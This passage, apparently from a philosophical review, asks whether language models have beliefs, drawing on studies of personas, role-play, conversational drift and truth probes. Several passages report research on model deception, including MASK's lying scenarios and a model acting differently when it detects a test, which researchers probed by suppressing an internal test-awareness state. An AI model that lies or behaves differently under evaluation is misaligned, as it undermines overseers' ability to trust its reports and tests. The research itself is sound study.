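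Alternatively, one persona might exist in many conversations at once. Suppose a user loses her account, starts again and coaxes Aura back. It is natural to say she has found the same Aura. But if two users tell Aura conflicting news, Aura will believe one thing in one conversation and the opposite in the other. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person whose beliefs change over time because of new experiences. The comparison is fair, but if we have to specify the conversation to say what Aura believes, knowing the persona doesn't help us much in predicting that belief.

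Counting one persona across many conversations also requires clear boundaries between personas, and the evidence for them is limited. Beckmann and Butlin rely largely on one study, which asked three open models to play 275 roles and compared the resulting activations. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. Having few dimensions would make personas easier to describe, but it wouldn't show where one persona ends and another begins.

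Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether models stand by what their characters say. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They wrote an outdated claim into the character's answer, such as that an invisible ether carries light, and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After training on 300 answers in character, the model defended outdated claims only 14% of the time and true claims 65% of the time. It often gave up a claim while still talking like the character.

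A more intensive method also trained the model on a written account of each character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself. This raised the rate to 62%, and the model reasoned from the outdated claims in 70% of tests, up from 35%. These results are stronger evidence of a belief in the ether, but because the training changed the weights, we could as easily attribute that belief to the newly trained model as to a persona.

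### Five openings to the same case

Smolin and Wilder, who found that a single number predicts many of a strong model's answers about a case, also measured how much that number depends on the instance. They gave 30 cases from each of their three domains to Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, the model first reasoned about the question, such as how likely a patient was to have kidney disease, without being told to settle on a number. The researchers collected five of these openings per case and asked for a probability five separate times from the end of each, which gave 25 answers per case and 750 per model in each domain.

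Some of the variation among the 25 answers comes from differences between the openings, and the rest appears even after the same opening. The share that comes from the openings is

variance between openings / (variance between openings + variance within openings)

The share of the variance in answers that came from differences between openings was typically about 0.5. For example, if the average answers after different openings have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and answers after the same opening also have a standard deviation of 10 points around their average, the share is 10²/(10² + 10²) = 0.5.

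In another experiment, the researchers collected 20 openings per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. A model's answers usually predicted its other answers after the same opening better than they predicted its answers after a different one. They still predicted its answers after other openings to some extent, as we would expect if instances share what they learned in training.

So we should predict an instance's next answer from its own earlier answers where we can. This doesn't show that each instance is a separate believer. A doctor who considers the same patient on Monday and again on Tuesday may reach different estimates, and we would say that one doctor has an unsettled opinion. The share also doesn't measure how far apart the estimates are, since it would still be 0.5 if both standard deviations were one point. And because the models reasoned afresh before stating each probability,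 the variation after a shared opening may include further changes of mind as well as random differences in reporting.

### A new belief, a role or a lie?

Researchers who compare a model's answers in two contexts often assume that its belief is the same in both. According to Smith and colleagues, a change of context might alter the belief, start a role-play or lead the model to deceive someone.

Suppose the owner tells the household assistant, in an added instruction, that there is no alcohol in the house, although the camera showed lager an hour ago. A visitor asks for a beer, and the assistant says that there is none. It could give this same answer because it has concluded that somebody removed the lager, because it thinks the owner has set up a game, or because it is helping to hide the lager, which it thinks the owner wants.

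As with the teenage son, the weekly grocery order would help reveal a lie. It might also reveal a role-play, depending on whether the assistant treats the order as part of the game.

Smith and colleagues found examples of this difficulty. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether they are secure. MASK would count a false reassurance as dishonest. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one, but it also described itself snapping to attention and keeping its face calm, as if it were writing a novel. Actors and novelists say false things that they expect their audience to recognize as fiction, and Gemini may have been doing something similar. When the researchers told it that it could stop role-playing and asked about its real identity, it nearly always stopped playing the agent.

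When Gemini's instructions said that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it was hard to persuade otherwise, although convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked. Instructions to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. That is plausible, since evidence should be able to change a belief. But companies often give chatbots new names and expect them to keep using them, so Gemini may have treated the statement as a firmer instruction than a request to pretend.

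An apparent lie can also have a simpler explanation. In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Someone trying to fool the user would not have admitted this, so Gemma seems to have been trying to refuse while still giving a letter.

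Asking more questions doesn't always settle the matter, because each question becomes part of the context. Telling a model it can stop role-playing, for example, suggests that it was playing a role.

### What changes during a conversation

We can safely pool a model's answers from different points in a conversation if the conversation doesn't affect them. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check this. It treats a trait as a score, such as the percentage of questions that a model answers truthfully. A trait is stationary if its score has the same probability distribution in each successive stretch of the conversation. It is reflective if the expected score in a new stretch equals the score in an earlier one. For example, if three of the first ten answers in a conversation are true, a model with reflective truthfulness will tend to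 answer about 30% of the next questions truthfully.

Ward and colleagues wrote conversation histories themselves and measured what the models did next. GPT-4 was about equally harmless whatever the history contained, while an older model, davinci, became more harmful after harmful answers. Ten untruthful answers made GPT-4's truthfulness more erratic but hardly changed its average. GPT-4 mirrored longer untruthful histories, unlike the weaker models. They suggest that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern.

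In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed two conversations to Gemma 3 27B as though it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma then answered yes-or-no questions correctly, with denials of conscious experience counted as correct.

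| Questions about | With no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| What kind of model it is | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Its consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 78% | Not reported | 0% |

Gemma's general knowledge barely changed, while its answers on the topic of the conversation followed the earlier replies attributed to it. We could pool its answers about general facts across these conversations, but not its answers about chakras. The researchers tried only a few conversations, so we don't know how common such large shifts are.

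A low score doesn't show that a model has lost a belief. When the researchers told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and included a couple of reversed answers, it got only 12% of the general questions right. A model that no longer knew the facts would have scored about 50% by guessing, so Gemma must have used the right answers to choose the wrong ones. The chakras score is harder to interpret, because someone who sincerely believed in chakras would also score 0%.

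Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and Gemma's internal representation of which answers were factual switched with each speaker. Clearly fictional stories changed these representations much less. Beliefs that changed with every speaker would be of little use in predicting anything outside the argument, even if one could attribute them to two personas with opposite beliefs taking turns.

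### People speak in roles too

An actor playing Macbeth says that he has killed the king, and a barrister says that her client is innocent. We rarely have trouble telling their roles from their beliefs, partly because each has one memory that lasts through every role. The actor can tell us afterwards what he was thinking on stage. His own beliefs also guide the performance, so he avoids the edge of the stage even while pretending to see a dagger in the air.

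Charitable interpreters also rely on shared needs. Smith and colleagues point out that even animals usually want food, safety or a mate, but it is much less certain what a language model wants, if it wants anything.

An actor playing a character still knows he is on a stage, and we can look for something similar in a model. Suppose Anna asks the household assistant to talk like a pirate whose ship has run out of grog. It says there isn't a drop aboard, but it leaves beer off the weekly order because the fridge camera shows six bottles. The same belief about the fridge guides its orders whichever character it is playing, so we have good reason to attribute that belief to the instance rather than to the pirate. If it ordered more beer because the pirate had none, we would have less reason to think the instance had beliefs separate from the character's.

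It is less clear what in a chatbot corresponds to the actor at home. A chatbot that drops a role usually returns to being the helpful assistant, but developers trained it to play that character too. However, investigators can copy a conversation with a chatbot and try a hundred different next questions without any of them affecting the others, which they can't do with an actor.

People would be harder to interpret if their memories were divided. In the *Selfridge Lecture*, Chalmers draws parallels between language models and the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. Suppose a worker says at the office that his employer is honest, and says at home, after reading the newspaper, that it is corrupt. Before calling him inconsistent, we would want to know whether he had ever been able to compare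 the two opinions.

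## Does looking inside a model settle what behaviour leaves open?

Nobody can read the office worker's opinion of his employer from his brain, but anyone who has a language model's weights can record every number the network calculates while producing an answer, change some of those numbers and run the model again. Two hypotheses that predict the same responses in every test may still predict different activity inside the model.

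Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes work by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Partway through training, the network got every training sum right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. Much later, it got the new sums right as well, using a general internal method that placed the numbers on a circle and added them there. A tester who asked only about the training sums would have recorded a perfect score both times and missed the change in method.

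Someone who knows how a network adds has a reason to expect correct answers to sums that nobody has tried. A network that computed quus, which differs from addition for some numbers, would need extra machinery for the exceptions. Carnap hoped to learn something like this from his robot's blueprint, but nobody has such a full account of a large language model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for something more limited, an inner state that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

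Researchers look inside models partly because they think behaviour tells us so little. For example, there isn't much point in offering bets to a language model that can't collect its winnings and may not want them. Models now do much more than produce text, so this argument has become weaker. But researchers still have far better access to a network than to a brain. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each small block of tissue in a brain scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas researchers can read the activity of every unit in a network exactly.

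### How a truth probe works

As a model processes a sentence, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. To build a truth probe, researchers run many true and false statements through the model and save the activations from one layer. They then train a simple classifier to predict from the activations alone whether each statement is true, and test it on new statements. A linear probe multiplies each activation a by a weight w, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

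reading = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)))

Suppose a layer had only two activations per statement. The table gives invented activations for four statements and the readings of two probes. Probe A gives both activations a weight of 1, while Probe B gives the left-hand one a weight of 2 and the right-hand one a weight of 0. Both probes have b = 0.

| Statement | Activations | Probe A | Probe B |
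|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1, 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1, −1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1, −1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Paris is not in France | −1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

If researchers trained and tested only on statements without "not", both probes would score perfectly. But Probe A is useless on statements with "not", because it relies partly on an activation that tracks truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. The training statements fit more than one rule, as Nora's past sums did.

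Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, similarly found that an early probe by Azaria and Mitchell failed to generalise in very basic ways. On a set of common facts, adding negated statements reduced the probe's accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated statements. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, cite later work that may explain the failure. In that work, Bürger and colleagues found one direction in models' activations that tracks truth in general and another that also depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

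A probe can also miss information that the activations contain. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict a reasoning model's final answer from its activations at different points in its reasoning. Linear probes did little better than guessing, but probes that combined activations from many tokens succeeded.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a state found by a probe is like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

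Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs, such as whether Paris is in France. This rules out states unrelated to truth, which couldn't help explain the model's success, but not states that track something close to truth, such as what most Westerners believe or what is easy to verify online. Researchers need settled facts to train and test a probe, and on those these properties usually coincide with truth. They may differ from truth on the questions we most want to ask, such as what a model thinks about free will.

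Judging a probe by its accuracy is a form of charity, because it assumes that the model's beliefs are mostly true. It can therefore penalise a probe for correctly detecting a false belief. If a model has come to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, a good probe should classify that false claim as something the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs and hope that a probe that reads those reliably can then find false ones.

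Coherence requires a probe's readings to fit together. If a probe gives 0.9 to "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should give about 0.9 to "the dog is to the left of the cup" and about 0.1 to the denial of either. The probe should also work on combinations of statements. This rules out Probe A, and any state that depends on how we word a statement. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to about 1. But coherence isn't enough by itself, because the facts of an imaginary world would be coherent too.

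The standard of uniformity requires the same probe to work on different subjects, such as cities and plants. Otherwise we couldn't use it on a subject where we didn't already know the answers. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would fail this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model might still have beliefs in some sense, and they include the standard partly because it makes a representation useful to investigators.

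The requirement that a model use information rules out information that is present in the model but doesn't affect its output. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the model might have stored only the moves, and the probes might have computed the board from those. To check, Li and colleagues edited the activations to change what was on a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

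Testing whether a model uses a belief is harder, for the reason Chisholm gave. A model trying to deceive us would rely on its actual beliefs as much as an honest one, but would say different things.

### Do models meet the standards?

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested models against all four standards, using linear probes on the network's main stream of activations and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing the activations along a direction a probe had found reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard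 philosophical accounts.

The moderate result for coherence matters because the earlier probes failed there. The evidence of use also needs careful interpretation, because pushing activations along a direction that meant "answer yes" would change a model's answers without changing any belief. If a push towards "there is no beer in the fridge" made our household assistant order beer as well as say that there was none, we would have better evidence that the direction represents a belief.

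Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied how competing answers affect a model's choice. They might tell a model that the capital of France is New York, then ask it for the capital and let it reason before answering. To see which answer was dominant inside the network, they copied activations from its reasoning into a separate run with the neutral prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", replacing the activations for "x", and checked whether the model went on to mention Paris or New York. If 60% of the copied activations produced "Paris" and 20% produced "New York", the dominance of Paris would be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

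The table gives the median dominance of the true answer over the false one on questions of this kind. A negative value means the false answer was dominant.

| What the prompt added | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
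| The false claim, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |

The models tended to choose whichever answer was dominant. When the researchers amplified the other answer inside the network, the balance between the two shifted in the intended direction 67% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures include shifts too small to change the answer, but they are still good evidence that the internal competition affects the choice.

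Finding that a network represents New York is limited evidence that it believes New York is the capital of France, because it may represent the city in the course of rejecting that claim. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over all of the reasoning to reduce this problem, but their measure still detects the city's name, not the claim.

### From active concepts to beliefs

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that finding concepts is not enough. The concepts of killing and of people might both be active in a system that represents an order to kill people, but also in one that represents an order not to. Even when we know the whole proposition, the system might believe it, want it to be true or only be supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers proposes that researchers explain AI systems in terms of such attitudes to propositions.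 The long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. Part of the log for our household assistant might read:

- Judgement (credence 0.95): there is beer in the fridge.
- Goal: order only what the house has run out of.
- Action: leave beer off the order.

A complete log might never end, since anyone who believes there is beer arguably also believes that there is beer or gin, beer or rum, and so on. Chalmers suggests that the log could include only attitudes active at the time, which would be in the activations, and leave out inactive beliefs stored in the weights.

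Existing methods could supply parts of a log. Probes can detect some whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but they need labelled examples and don't obviously extend to goals. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into millions of separate features, can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but are less suited to finding propositions. A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences, but these may leave out or misstate what led to the answer.

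Complete access to the network would still leave some questions open. For example, no probe could distinguish the models trained on Earth and Twin Earth, because both their weights and their activations would match. Chalmers suggests that interpreters could either take the surroundings into account or describe the belief more loosely, as being about "the clear liquid around here".

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that, by the standards of several leading theories of representation, language models already represent the world. Depending on the theory, a representation must carry information, help cause behaviour, take part in sensible reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. The Othello model's internal representation of the board carries information and affects its moves. As evidence of shared structure, they cite an experiment with GPT-3,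 trained only on text. After seeing which numerical codes went with shades of red, it could work out which went with shades of blue. They think training counts as selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein treat whether models have beliefs as a separate question, because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. Coding agents make long plans and carry them out, which suggests they have such dispositions. But their goals come from users, and a small change in wording can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the variation. They leave the question open, but expect representationalists to find it easier to answer than interpretationists,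 because researchers can look inside models so freely.

### Why behaviour may have to come first

Friedman and Duede think that internal findings are too fragile to show what a model believes, partly because researchers choose which concepts to look for. Probes on the Othello model give very different results depending on whether researchers label the pieces "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect what experts widely believe.

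Their main objection is that current probes can't distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. A builder who expects a job to cost £8,000 may plan on £10,000 to be safe. Acceptances guide action, occur on many subjects and have to fit together to some degree, so they could do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. But acceptances vary with what is at stake, whereas beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts. Suppose the household assistant sees that some milk is a day past its date. If the assistant throws the milk away when a baby is going to drink it, but would use the same milk for pancakes, it may accept that the milk is bad without believing that it is.

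Friedman and Duede borrow an argument from neuroscience that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. They would therefore begin with behaviour in realistic contexts, varying a model's instructions, tools and conversation history. They recommend severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false.

This is a good argument against relying on a probe in a single context. It doesn't show that probes can't help detect acceptance, because researchers could also vary the stakes and the evidence while running a probe. Slocum and colleagues did something like this when they compared a probe's readings with and without an instruction to doubt. Friedman and Duede also concede that a model's behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, so their method leaves open what the model would do in untested contexts. Internal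 evidence was meant to help answer that question.

### Is it circular to check probes against behaviour?

A probe that we trust only because it agrees with behaviour can still tell us something that behaviour doesn't. Similarly, scientists first checked radiocarbon dating on objects whose age they already knew, and they now use it on bones that come with no records. This isn't circular, but it assumes that carbon-14 decays at the same rate in the bones. Applying a probe to a new case also requires an assumption, that the state it reads means the same thing there as in the familiar cases where it was checked.

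Santos-Grueiro's theorem still applies if researchers only record activations during tests. Two hypotheses could predict the same responses and activations in those tests but make different predictions about other contexts. The weights are better evidence because they help determine the model's whole policy, but researchers lack a general way to work out what the weights imply for other contexts without running the model. An account like the one Nanda and colleagues gave of clock addition would let them do this, but a probe that reads one property does not.

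Researchers can also use what they find inside a model to produce new behaviour. Suppose an assistant acts on the presence of beer only in conversations that look like tests. If researchers found and suppressed the internal state that marks a conversation as a test, they might see how the assistant behaves outside tests while still testing it. Anthropic ran this kind of experiment when it changed the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an edit might put the network into a state that no real context would produce, and its behaviour may then be a poor guide to what the model ordinarily does.

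A simple experiment could measure how much a probe adds to what a model states. Smolin and Wilder predicted models' decisions about patients from the probabilities the models stated. Researchers could add a probe's reading as a second predictor and test whether it improves predictions of decisions they hadn't used to train the probe. An improvement would mean the probe provides information about the model's dispositions that was missing from the model's statements.

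### When a probe and behaviour disagree

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that probes found information about the direction of cause and effect in models' activations that the models' yes-or-no answers did not express. Suppose, similarly, that a probe classifies "there is beer in the fridge" as true while the household assistant says there is none. Our conclusion should depend on how reliable the probe is and on what we think belief is. The table assumes that the probe has done well on all four standards elsewhere, and that nothing excuses the assistant's behaviour. "Dispositionalist" here means someone who counts only outward behaviour.

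| Evidence | Dispositionalist | Representationalist |
|---|---|---|
| The probe finds the belief, but behaviour in the tests doesn't fit it | The assistant may act on the belief in untested contexts, so look there | The assistant probably has the belief, so look for what keeps it from showing |
| The probe finds the belief, but the whole policy doesn't fit it | The assistant doesn't have the belief | The assistant may have the belief, if the state plays the right role inside the network |
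| The probe finds nothing, but the whole policy fits the belief | The assistant has the belief | The assistant may lack the belief, unless a better probe finds it |

For a dispositionalist, then, a probe's reading can help predict a model's behaviour, but it doesn't settle what the model believes. If the assistant said there was no beer but left beer off every order, the probe would have predicted behaviour that the assistant's answer concealed. Once the investigator knew how the assistant would behave in every situation, the reading would add nothing.

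A representationalist treats the reading as evidence of the belief itself, which could still matter after every behavioural question had been answered. But a representationalist can't count every state that carries information as a belief. A representation of beer that never affected the assistant's conclusions or plans would fail the standard of use. In practice, supporters of the two views will therefore often recommend the same experiments.

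Representationalists and dispositionalists can disagree about the two cake models that refuse to discuss temperatures. Suppose training has hidden the models' difference in every context, but a probe that works well on models that answer freely reads 350°F as correct in one and 450°F in the other. Putnam's scientists reasoned similarly when they learned to decode ordinary people's brains and then applied the method to people who never showed pain. A representationalist could reasonably conclude that the models disagree about cakes. A dispositionalist who counts only outward behaviour would have to say that they don't. On an account like Schwitzgebel's, which also counts private reasoning, it would matter whether the difference leads to further conclusions inside the networks, such as how long to leave the cake in the oven.
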